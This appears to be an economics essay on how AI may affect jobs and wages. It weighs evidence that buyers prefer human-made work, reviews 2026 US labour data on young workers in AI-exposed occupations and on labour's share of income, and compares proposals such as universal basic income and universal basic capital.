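Imas includes nurses, therapists, teachers, childcare workers, clergy and guides in the relational sector, so it would not consist mainly of artists. He counts nearly 50 million Americans who already work in fields such as education, care and hospitality. But machines can't yet do most of the work in these fields, so the figure doesn't show how many people would keep their jobs because customers prefer a person. In the June 2026 interview with Patel, Imas described a doctor whose paperwork and other tasks AI has taken over. If patients pay more to hear the diagnosis from a person, that remaining part of the job is relational.

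### Rich households and a coffee chain

The rich already spend heavily on services that people provide. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and Imas reports much larger ratios for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. But no machine could teach a class or run a restaurant as well as people do, so this spending doesn't show whether the rich would have chosen people over an equally good machine.

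Imas gives Starbucks as an example of a firm that did have the choice. The company automated more of its coffee-making and ran its shops with fewer workers, but decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay. This suggests that customers value being served by a person, but Starbucks changed the seats and cups at the same time as the staffing, and those changes could also explain why customers stayed. Customers may also have disliked slow or impersonal service rather than automation itself.

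### T-shirts and art prints

Experiments can separate these explanations. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2024) tested whether people value a thing more when others can't have it. They gave 118 people, in groups of four, six or eight, the chance to buy a custom T-shirt with $15 they had just earned. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one, two or three people from buying. The others then wrote down the most they would pay. The median was $5 in these groups and $2.50 for the same shirt in groups where everyone could buy.

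In a second experiment, 274 people took part in auctions for a single shirt. Barring people at random raised the average bid by 78 cents, a large effect given that the average bid across all the auctions was $1.41. Barring those who had said they wanted the shirt least had a smaller effect. Imas and Madarász conclude that buyers enjoy owning what others want and can't get.

But the participants in these experiments were not choosing between human and machine work. A company could sell a one-of-a-kind shirt made by machine, and a private beach is exclusive without any labour. For exclusivity to create jobs, people must find human work more exclusive than machine work.

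Imas tested this with Graelin Mandel by having people bid for physical art prints. A human-made print gained 44% in value when it was the only copy instead of one of many, while an AI-made print gained 21%. The buyers seem to have felt that an AI could always produce another. If prints of both kinds sold for $100 as part of a large edition, a unique one would fetch $144 from a human artist and $121 from an AI. (In the interview, Imas said that exclusivity made no difference to the AI prints, so the size of the gap is unclear.)

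These results are weak evidence about nursing. A nurse's hour is already exclusive, since she can't spend it with two patients at once, but hardly any patient wants it because others go without. Patients want to feel safe and understood, which a study of prints can't measure. Comparing nursing to prints may understate the value of human contact, because the buyer of a print never meets the artist. It may also overstate people's loyalty to human providers, because a nurse's mistake can cause harm, while a disappointing print doesn't.

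Teaching comes a little closer. Some parents pay for a private tutor to get their child ahead of other children, the kind of rivalry Imas has in mind. But they are buying exam results, and would presumably switch to an AI tutor that produced better ones.

### What people say and what they pay

People consistently say they prefer human work. In the survey *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments in which people liked the same painting less, or rated it less beautiful, when they believed a machine had made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found a similar drop in ratings for creative writing, which persisted despite several attempts to remove it.

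The evidence on payment is less consistent. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story and told some of them that an AI had written it. Those readers rated it lower, but they spent as much time reading it and were willing to give up as much money to finish it as the others. Yet 40% of participants had said they would pay less for an AI story, according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025).

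In the largest of these tests with real money, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran a market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed games by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For other games, an AI wrote the instructions in a single message. Buyers then said how much they would pay to play each game for at least a minute instead of a basic version.

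Buyers in the first study offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. Professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators did better than amateurs, but the AI beat them too. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did. The gap between those two leads is small enough to be chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the human designers either. Buyers remembered the labels correctly for 93% of games, so they hadn't overlooked them.

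This is good evidence that a "designed by a human" label is not enough to create a job. But AI wrote the code for every game, so buyers were choosing between a little human involvement and none. They also never met the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that a buyer's familiarity with a particular maker might have more effect. They are unsure whether the result extends to markets with stars, such as music.

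*Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which listeners liked AI songs more than human ones. When they learned that a song was AI-generated, they were less keen to hear it again and would pay less for it. Pop listeners accounted for most of the effect. In another experiment by the same researchers, using only electronic dance music, labeling songs as AI-generated didn't lower their ratings. Pop fans may care more than dance music fans about who is singing.

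Columbia Business School describes an exercise in which people valued AI-labelled art 62% less than human-labelled art. But they rated human-labelled art above the same work without a label only when they saw it next to AI-labelled art. The premium for human work might therefore be large in a shop that displays both kinds, and disappear in one that never mentions whether a person or an AI made the art.

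Human artists would also need a way to prove that they made their work. Game buyers who saw no labels estimated the chance that a person had designed a game at 59% for an AI-designed game and 58% for a human-designed one. *Beauty Is Human* finds that when people love a piece of AI art, they tend to think a human made it, which gives sellers a reason not to disclose the use of AI. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) predicts that human work could become a status good that buyers want more because it is expensive, but acknowledges that nobody has systematically documented such demand. Nurses and waiters have less need to prove that a person is doing the work, at least until robots can pass for people.

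### Would anyone refuse a better machine?

Restrepo doubts that the human touch can protect jobs for good. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from an AI that uses vast amounts of compute to treat illness, because it lacked the human touch. He therefore applies his ceiling on wages to therapists as well, though their ceiling may be high.

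Existing studies test much smaller gaps in quality. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, people in consultations about surgery said they would prefer a human doctor with less accurate information to an AI alone with more accurate information. This was true even in the groups that had used ChatGPT during the consultation. But the question was hypothetical, and they gave up nothing by choosing the doctor.

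Some researchers have tried to price such preferences by asking patients to choose between imaginary services. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of 27 such studies, found that patients would typically pay most for an AI that performed well and was easy to use. Patients valued each 1% increase in diagnostic accuracy at 8 to 26 cents. At that rate, a 20% increase would be worth $1.60 to $5.20, so a fairly small preference for human doctors would outweigh it. Parents of a seriously ill child would surely value accuracy far more.

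In *Preferences for digital health services among patients with chronic kidney disease*, adding a kidney specialist to a service run by a nurse was worth about 53 yuan to patients, and adding AI features was worth about 31. Patients may therefore want AI and people together, but these figures don't isolate the value of having a person involved, because the nurse was already human and the specialist brought extra expertise. In *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, 43 of 82 Australian adults wanted both AI and professionals for future support, 22 wanted only professionals and 16 wanted only AI. Participants liked that AI was free and available immediately.

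Restrepo's example of the sick child is convincing because parents want a cure, and a cure is equally good whoever provides it. They might still pay a nurse to sit with the child while the machine treats the illness, in which case the human part of the job would survive as a separate and probably smaller purchase. The argument works less well when the customer is paying for the person. Someone who wants to confess to a priest or play chess against a human grandmaster can't get that from a machine, however much compute it uses. In Restrepo's notation, α would be infinite for such work, but his definition of AGI rules that out.

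### Trammell's objection

Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, accepts that some goods need a human provider. He even shows that a mild preference for them could in theory carry labour's share of income all the way to 100%. He doesn't expect this to happen, because people keep inventing new things for machines to make. One of his formulas for a person's satisfaction shows both possibilities:

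satisfaction = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. As the quantity of either increases, the satisfaction it gives rises quickly at first and then levels off. N is the most satisfaction that any quantity of machine-made goods can give, and it rises when somebody invents a new kind of good. The maximum for human services is 1.

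The table shows the share of spending that goes to human services when each person can have one unit of them. N starts at 10, so machine-made goods can give ten times as much satisfaction as human services.

| Machine-made goods per person | Nothing new to buy (N stays at 10) | New goods keep pace (N rises with K) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

If N stays fixed, people with 100 units of machine-made goods have so much of everything that one more unit is almost worthless to them. The price of these goods falls faster than their quantity rises, so nearly all spending goes to human work. If N rises as fast as K, buyers never tire of machine-made goods and the human share dwindles. At some rate of invention between these two, the human share stays constant. For example, when machine-made goods increase from 10 units to 100, N has to rise from 10 to about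 30 to keep the human share at 9%.

Having more machines therefore doesn't guarantee that they take a larger share of the economy. Patel pointed out in the interview that the world has at least a trillion times as many transistors as it once did, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, according to work by the economist Chad Jones. For a long time, the price of computation fell faster than its quantity grew.

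Trammell thinks the invention of new goods will usually keep spending from concentrating on work that is valued because a person does it. He gives the example of an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 (1400 in the interview with Patel) who sees people making horses, cheese and yurts and expects them to get better at it. Nobody can use an endless number of horses, while a song will always take a singer's time, so the economist predicts that people will eventually spend all their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers and instead buy cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could have replaced.

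For the same reason, Trammell is wary of evidence from today's rich. In a comment on Imas's essay, he writes that the rich have spent more than the poor on human-made goods since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet performers still receive a share close to zero. Spending by the rich shows what people buy when they have more money and the same goods to choose from, but growth also changes which goods are available.

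Coca-Cola is his example of a product people love for being itself. The original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today because other firms kept inventing new drinks, even though each was a poor copy of Coke. Services provided by people could similarly lose sales to machine-made goods that don't resemble them.

Trammell adds that human services take up time. A theatre ticket often costs more than a cinema ticket, yet people spend much more in total on films. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, he argues, people might not give up an evening of it even for a free human performance. Under one of his formulas, people stop using human services altogether once machines offer a better use of their time. This result depends on the assumption that the tenth hour with a person is as enjoyable as the first, and people who get bored would instead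 divide their time between human and machine services.

A product could include some human work without taking up the buyer's time, like a machine-made jumper with one stitch sewn by a person. Trammell doubts that many people would care about the stitch. Even if they did, one person could add the stitch to many jumpers, so the preference would support very few jobs.

Trammell also argues that rivalry, which Imas expects to favour human work, can favour machines. Armies, lawyers and advertisers need to outdo their opponents, so they may keep buying more machine output however much they already have. Rich people can compete by owning sports teams and rocket companies instead of employing servants. Trammell expects the preference for human providers to slow the fall in labour's share without reversing it. He allows that the share could settle at a low level, perhaps under 5%, or that a few top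 entertainers could earn most of it. Wages could still rise in either case.

### Is the singer a fair test?

Imas replies that Trammell is asking about the very long run, while his own question is where people will spend and work as AI makes goods cheap. He also thinks performers are the wrong example. If the Mongolian economist had predicted that people would spend most of their money on services in general, including teaching and medicine, he would have been roughly right about today's rich countries.

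But those services grew while machines couldn't do most of the work, so their growth doesn't show whether customers would have chosen a person over a machine. Live performance is a better test in this respect, because recordings have competed with live music for over a century. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in the sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP.

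People still care about human singers, but a recording lets one singer serve millions of listeners. A strong preference for human work may therefore create little employment if technology can copy the work. Nursing and childcare are more promising sources of employment, since each patient or child needs some of a particular person's time.

Trammell concedes that people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play far better. He thinks people may never prefer robot football either, but he doubts that such examples will make up a large part of the economy.

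### How money leaves the human economy

Patel describes another way the human share could shrink. A barista pays a human dancing teacher, who pays a human therapist, but all three also buy food, medicine and electronics that machines make. The factories buy from other machines and don't hire baristas or therapists. Money keeps leaving the human economy, and producing machine-made goods doesn't bring it back.

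Money spent on machine-made goods can return to workers when the machines' owners spend it on human services. If workers and owners all spend 30% of their income on these services, workers receive 30% of all income, however often the money passes through a factory first. If workers still spend 30% but owners spend only 10%, with the rest going to machine-made goods and new machines, workers' share falls to 12.5%.

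Imas argues that great fortunes have usually paid for libraries and other things that win admiration, and that investing will become less attractive once there are enough machines. But if most wealth goes to the owners who save the most, as Trammell expects, almost everyone could want human company and this would still have little influence on the economy, because a preference affects markets in proportion to the money spent on it.

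### Children who grow up with AI

Everyone in these experiments learned what to expect of other people before AI could hold a good conversation. A child who has had an AI tutor since the age of four may not feel that anything is missing from the tutor's lessons. Imas considers this an open question, and has heard many people argue that patients will come to see AI therapists as better than human ones.

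He offers an evolutionary reason to expect the preference to last. People who want human company are more likely to find a partner and have children than people who are content with an AI, so natural selection should favour the preference. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in future. Evolution is also slow, and tastes can change a lot from one generation to the next. A lasting desire for friends and partners wouldn't necessarily make people want a human accountant, or even a human therapist.

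If most conversations were with machines, people might instead come to value human attention more, as some now value handmade furniture. No study has yet followed children who grew up with capable AI into adulthood, so both possibilities are guesses.

### What researchers would need to measure

Imas says that economists lack the data to tell which jobs are relational. He proposes offering people a service done entirely by machine, alongside versions in which a person does one task, and measuring how much more they would pay for the human part. The experiments on stories and games show that such studies need real payments. The studies should also cover care and teaching, use machines at least as good as the human providers, and last long enough for people to get used to the machines.

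Imas's prediction requires people not only to prefer human work but also to pay a larger premium for it as their incomes grow. Suppose a patient who earns $50,000 a year pays $1,000 extra for human doctors. If her income rises tenfold and she still pays $1,000, the premium falls from 2% of her income to 0.2%. The premium would have to reach $10,000 to stay at 2%. Researchers could estimate how the premium changes with income by offering the same choices to people with very different incomes, or to the same people before and after a large rise in income.

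Trammell's side of the argument is harder to test, because nobody can say how much they would spend on something that doesn't exist yet. Economists could instead use Hubmer's method of tracing how much of each purchase ends up as wages to compare new products, as they appear, with the ones they displace. If households at the same real income keep switching to products with a smaller share of the price going to wages, new machine-made goods are drawing spending away from human work, even if people say they prefer it.

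## What labour markets show so far

AI already does some of the office work that people moved into as farms and factories needed fewer workers. Employment records can show whether workers are still finding other work to move into, although nobody can yet observe an economy in which machines do every job.

Most people in the United States who want jobs still have them. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its estimate of the jobs added in September from 60,000 to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

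A low unemployment rate can hide a loss of work because people who stop looking for a job are not counted as unemployed. The American labour force shrank by a million over the year. Some of those people may have given up looking, while others retired or left the country. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, believes the economy is at or near full employment and that employers are competing for a shrinking pool of workers. Such competition normally pushes pay up, but hourly pay rose only 3.0% over the year while prices rose about 3.7%.

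If AI were replacing people on a large scale, firms would be producing as much as before in far fewer hours. Doing the same work in a tenth fewer hours would raise output per hour by 11%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is close to the average since 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) points out that output had been growing for several quarters while hours barely changed. It considers AI one possible reason, along with other gains in efficiency and better matching of workers to jobs.

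### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals could miss a problem that affects only a small group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, November 2025) reported a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers in those occupations was stable.

The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Software developers and customer service representatives are highly exposed, and construction workers are not. The 16% figure allows for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales.

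The August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others.

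The 16% and 19% figures measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the shortfall grew. By the 2026 paper's simpler method, it rose from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay in exposed occupations hardly changed relative to other occupations, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

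The researchers also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its AI model Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people tended to hand whole tasks to Claude. Their employment showed no similar pattern in occupations where people mainly used Claude to help with their own work, and employment of workers over 40 grew faster in those occupations. Autor and colleagues found a similar contrast between automation and augmentation in a century of patents.

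### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates could produce the same pattern. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. The adjustment might remove the effect of something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but it might also remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

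Employment in the two groups had also diverged before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic gain, and that reversal was more or less complete by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, which a simple return to normal can't explain.

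Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, because the Federal Reserve began raising them eight months before ChatGPT appeared. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI fell during those months. AI could not have done much of this work in 2022. But with additional controls, the decline among entry-level workers becomes notable only in 2024, when AI was more capable and more firms used it. The gap also kept widening after interest rates had peaked.

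A more serious doubt concerns its size. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP records, but by only 2.2 points in a much broader Census Bureau survey, where the true figure could be zero. ADP's clients include relatively few small firms, and more of their workers are in exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) attributes part of the difference to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. AI may well account for some of the fall in hiring, but 19% is probably too high an estimate for the whole country.

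### Why other studies found stability

Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab looked for broader effects by tracking how American workers were distributed across occupations. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* summarizes their results for the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed, and unemployed people had not become more likely to have worked in exposed jobs. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived, but the speedup began before ChatGPT's release.

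These findings are compatible with the Stanford ones. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19% shortfall among these exposed young workers therefore amounts to at most about 1% of all jobs, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss. The Budget Lab researchers write that their method would detect widespread disruption but could miss smaller effects.

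Their data stop in August 2025, before the large improvements in AI over the following year, but more recent figures are similar. SIEPR reports that between 2022 and early 2026 the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. A large Danish study found that AI changed which tasks people did, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings.

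### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) uses radiologists to explain this stability. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training as radiologists, because AI would read scans better than humans within five or ten years. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet hospitals are short of radiologists. Reading a scan is only one of their tasks. They also compare it with the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is, explain the result to others and sign the report.

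The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their book *Messy Jobs* that most jobs combine tasks that the same person has to do, so automating one task doesn't remove the need for the worker. The shortage of radiologists is weaker evidence for this argument than it looks, because an ageing population needs more scans whether or not AI helps to read them.

Some bundles of tasks offer little protection. Jason Furman was a junior staff member at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in the 1990s and later chaired it under President Obama. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that AI directed by senior colleagues could do 95% of his first job, which was mostly analysis and drafting. He thinks it couldn't do the chair's job, which consisted largely of meetings, speeches and testimony to Congress. This is his opinion, and former colleagues have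 disputed it. But if junior jobs contain more work that people can do alone at a computer than senior ones, firms would cut back on hiring beginners first, as the ADP records suggest they have.

Firms have also been slow to reorganise around AI. SIEPR, citing the Census Bureau's survey, reports that about 20% of American firms use AI. Only 5% of firms in the census data report any effect on employment, and gains are as common as losses. Many companies have blamed AI for layoffs, but some of them had hired too many people during the pandemic or wanted to free up money to invest in AI.

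### Where the missing workers went

Because the change has come mainly through hiring, most of the people affected never had the job. They don't appear in counts of layoffs, and nobody can follow them from an old employer to a new one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do cite suggestive evidence from California that graduates in exposed jobs have lost work at higher rates.

Many young people seem to have found less exposed work. In the ADP sample, the fall in exposed jobs alone would have cut employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by about 6%, but growth in other jobs limited the overall fall to 1.9%. Over the same period, employment grew in every older age group, and by 11% among people aged 35 to 40. The sample includes only firms that stayed in business throughout, so it exaggerates growth. Some young people didn't find other work. The unemployment rate of recent graduates reached 5.6% in early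 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier.

There are also signs of new demand for workers. Over the year to mid-2026, job advertisements for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations. In one study that SIEPR cites, firms' employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI, though firms that were already expanding may have been more likely to adopt it.

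It is much harder to tell whether AI is creating new kinds of job. The payroll study classifies workers using a list of occupations from 2010, so someone who supervises AI agents would be counted under an older occupation. Autor and colleagues' direct count of new work ends in 2023, and the census index lags behind new jobs, so it could be years before these sources show whether a wave of new jobs began in 2025.

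### Whether labour's share has really fallen

In the third quarter of 2026, employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income as pay and benefits, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which less than half of American income went to employees. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for the second quarter was higher, at 52.8%, but it was also the lowest in a series that starts in 1947.

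The two figures cover different people and different income. A self-employed plumber earns money partly from his labour and partly from his van and tools. The 49.6% figure counts none of his earnings as employee pay, while the bureau counts part of them as pay for labour, based on what employees earn per hour. The bureau's figure also covers only business outside farming, while gross domestic income covers the whole economy, including government and the rent that statisticians treat homeowners as paying themselves. Almost none of that rent goes to workers.

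Economists also disagree about how much of the long decline in labour's share is real. American statisticians used to treat a firm's spending on software and research as a running cost, like electricity. They began to count software as an investment in 1999 and research in 2013, and revised the figures for earlier years to match. In 2020 Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in *Econometrica* that this accounting change explained the entire decline.

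Suppose a firm produces goods worth 100 and pays its workers 60, including 10 to programmers writing software for its own use. Under the old rules, labour's share is 60%. Under the new rules, the software counts as additional output worth 10, which belongs to the firm's owners, so labour's share is 60 out of 110, or about 55%. If the firm moves more of its staff into programming and pays them 20 of the 60, the share falls to 60 out of 120, or 50%, although the workers and the owners receive the same amounts of money as before.

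The new rules make sense if software earns money for its owners for years, as a machine does. But software also goes out of date. If the firm had to replace all of it every year, subtracting the replacement cost would bring labour's share back to 60%.

Accounting is a less convincing explanation for the latest drop, because there was no comparable change in the rules. The bureau's measure of labour's share fell from 53.8% at the end of 2025 to 52.8% two quarters later. Labour's share falls whenever the price of what firms sell rises faster than the labour cost of producing it. That cost rose by only 1.4% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), while workers' hourly pay and benefits fell by 0.1% after inflation. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by 9% in the second quarter alone.

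AI might have contributed to the fall in labour's share by making workers more productive or by raising the profits of the firms that sell it, but a burst of inflation that wages have not yet caught up with could have had the same effect. Labour's share has fallen by eleven percentage points since 2000, and about ten of those points had already been lost by the end of 2025.

### What forecasters expect

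Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts forecasters into three camps.

| Camp | When AI will do many work tasks reliably | How strongly new jobs will appear | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Within 5 to 10 years | Weakly | Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek |
| Patient | After more than 10 years | Moderately | Arvind Narayanan, Daron Acemoglu |
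| Excited | Views differ | Strongly | Marc Andreessen, David Autor |

Amodei has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, expects record growth in jobs and wages. Autor is also optimistic, but he describes an outcome that good policy could bring about and says he isn't forecasting it. Tawil also counts Altman among the alarmed, even though Altman predicts that people will always find new things to do.

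Economists range from Korinek, who thinks labour could become optional for the economy, to Acemoglu, who sees little support for forecasts of extraordinary productivity gains soon. Tawil cites a survey in which academic economists expected AI to improve significantly by 2030 but, on average, did not expect "dramatically different economic outcomes".

The fall in entry-level hiring supports the alarmed, the stable mix of occupations supports the patient, and the growth of firms that adopted AI supports the excited. Amodei's five-year forecast could still come true, but unemployment is 4.0% and would have to rise very quickly.

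### What would tell the long-run models apart

These data show how workers adjust when AI can do part of their work, but not what would happen if it could do all of it, because every long-run model described so far is consistent with a calm labour market today. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages peak shortly before they collapse. In Restrepo's, a group of workers can be very well paid until AI learns the last task only they could do. Barnett expects wages to keep rising for years before land and energy become scarce. Smith and Imas expect plenty of work to remain in any case.

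A bad labour market wouldn't settle the matter either. Handloom weavers lost their living during an industrial revolution that eventually made workers far richer. A falling labour share is no better as a test, since Restrepo, Trammell and Imas all allow for one while disagreeing about much else. More specific observations would help to separate the models:

| Claim | What researchers could measure | What would count against it |
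|---|---|---|
| New tasks will keep going to people | Who does new kinds of work in their first few years | AI does most of it from the start |
| The cost of compute limits pay (Restrepo) | Fees for work that AI can do completely | Fees stay far above AI's price, even where buyers don't care who does the work |
| Scarce compute protects pay (Smith) | The cost of the compute that would replace an hour of human work | It falls well below current wages |
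| People will crowd into the last human tasks (Korinek and Suh) | Pay for work that AI can't do | Pay there keeps rising after most other work has gone |
| Land and energy will become too expensive (Barnett) | How much housing, food and electricity an hour's pay buys | It buys more, even as AI workers multiply |
| Richer buyers will want human providers (Imas) | Spending on human services where an equally good machine is available | The human share of spending falls as incomes rise |

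Researchers could start with occupations where AI comes closest to doing the whole job, such as translation and customer service. If translators' fees fell to the price of machine translation and stayed there, this would support Restrepo's limit on pay. What the former translators earned next would also matter. If many of them retrained as plumbers and electricians, pay in those trades could fall long before robots could do the work.

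## Income and purpose if human work is no longer needed

A translator who loses her work to AI can retrain as a plumber only while people still hire plumbers. If machines did that work more cheaply too, she would need income from a source other than wages. How much she would need depends on which things stay expensive.

### What abundance leaves scarce

In *Economics in the Age of AI*, the economist Ikeuchi imagines a society where AI and robots produce nearly everything. Land in popular city centres, energy, rare metals and compute would still be scarce. Status, public attention and political influence would be too, because not everyone can have more of them at the same time. AI could compose a million songs a day, for example, but nobody would have time to listen to most of them.

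Korinek calls "post-scarcity" a misnomer because economists consider a thing scarce whenever its price is above zero, however low. He prefers the term "material abundance". People today still worry about paying rent, even though they are twenty times richer than people in 1800, who would have found such wealth inconceivable.

Suppose 1,000 households want to live in a town's 100 beach houses. If everybody's income rises tenfold, the 100 richest households still get the houses, at perhaps ten times the old price. A family with a tiny share of an enormous economy could have all the food and clothes it wanted, but its chance of getting a beach house would depend on how its income compared with other people's.

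### How people could live better on lower wages

Barnett thinks wages could eventually fall below subsistence, but he doesn't expect most people to be poor. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, point out that people also receive dividends, rents, pensions and welfare payments, all of which could grow while wages collapsed. (They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible.)

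Take a couple who earn $80,000 a year and have $100,000 in a fund that owns shares across the whole economy and pays out 4% a year. AI then cuts their wages by 90%, while the economy and the fund both grow tenfold. The government also starts to pay every adult $30,000 a year. A second couple has the same wages but no savings. (The numbers are invented.)

| Yearly income | Before | After | After, without the government payment |
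|---|---|---|---|
| Couple with $100,000 in shares | $84,000 | $108,000 | $48,000 |
| Couple with no savings | $80,000 | $68,000 | $8,000 |

The couple with no savings have less money than before, but they may still live better. If their rent stays at $20,000 and everything else halves in price, the $48,000 they have left after rent buys as much as $96,000 used to, and they previously had $60,000 left. But if competition for land triples their rent, they have $8,000 left, which buys what $16,000 used to. Without the government payment, they couldn't afford even the old rent.

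Savings protect people only if they grow with the economy. Most of the average American's wealth is in a house, and Patel doubts that houses would keep up, since much of their value comes from being near other people. If land becomes as scarce as Barnett expects, homeowners might do much better than Patel predicts.

Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American output and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Paying about 270 million adults that much would cost some $40 trillion, more than the American economy produces today but about an eighth of what it would produce at ten times its size. But revenue wouldn't grow tenfold by itself, because governments now raise much of it from wages. Korinek expects them to turn to taxing consumption, and eventually AI capital.

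The essay compares humanity after automation to the citizens of Qatar, with AI in place of the migrants who make up about 94% of the country's workforce. Qatari citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. But Qatar's wealth comes mainly from gas that the state owns, so its citizens don't have to persuade private owners to share it. The comparison therefore supports public ownership more than the expectation that private wealth will spread.

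### Three ways to share the income

Owners of capital would receive most of the income, and few people own much capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites estimates of American inequality on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). The estimates are 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares.

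| Proposal | What people receive | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | A tax that owners of capital can't easily avoid, and payments that rise with their income |
| Universal basic capital | Shares that they can't sell | Years to build up, and a good choice of what to own |
| Compute as a public resource | Computing capacity, or the income from renting it out | A public claim on data centres, and high rents for compute |

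A universal income could start soonest. Amodei has suggested paying for one with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour (Knight 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). The payment would have to rise over time, because a fixed payment worth a fifth of average income today would be worth a fiftieth after incomes rose tenfold. Growiec and colleagues therefore suggest tying it to income from capital, though they expect the owners of capital to lobby against this and move their wealth to countries that tax it less.

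Universal basic capital avoids having to keep adjusting the payment, because the shares grow with the economy. But if people could sell their shares, ownership would soon become concentrated again. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues describe would make large firms hand over part of their stock to a public fund. To discourage firms from moving abroad, it would base each contribution on the firm's sales in the country. In the interview with Patel, Trammell suggested that the government could instead raise a broad tax, buy shares at the market price and give them to everyone.

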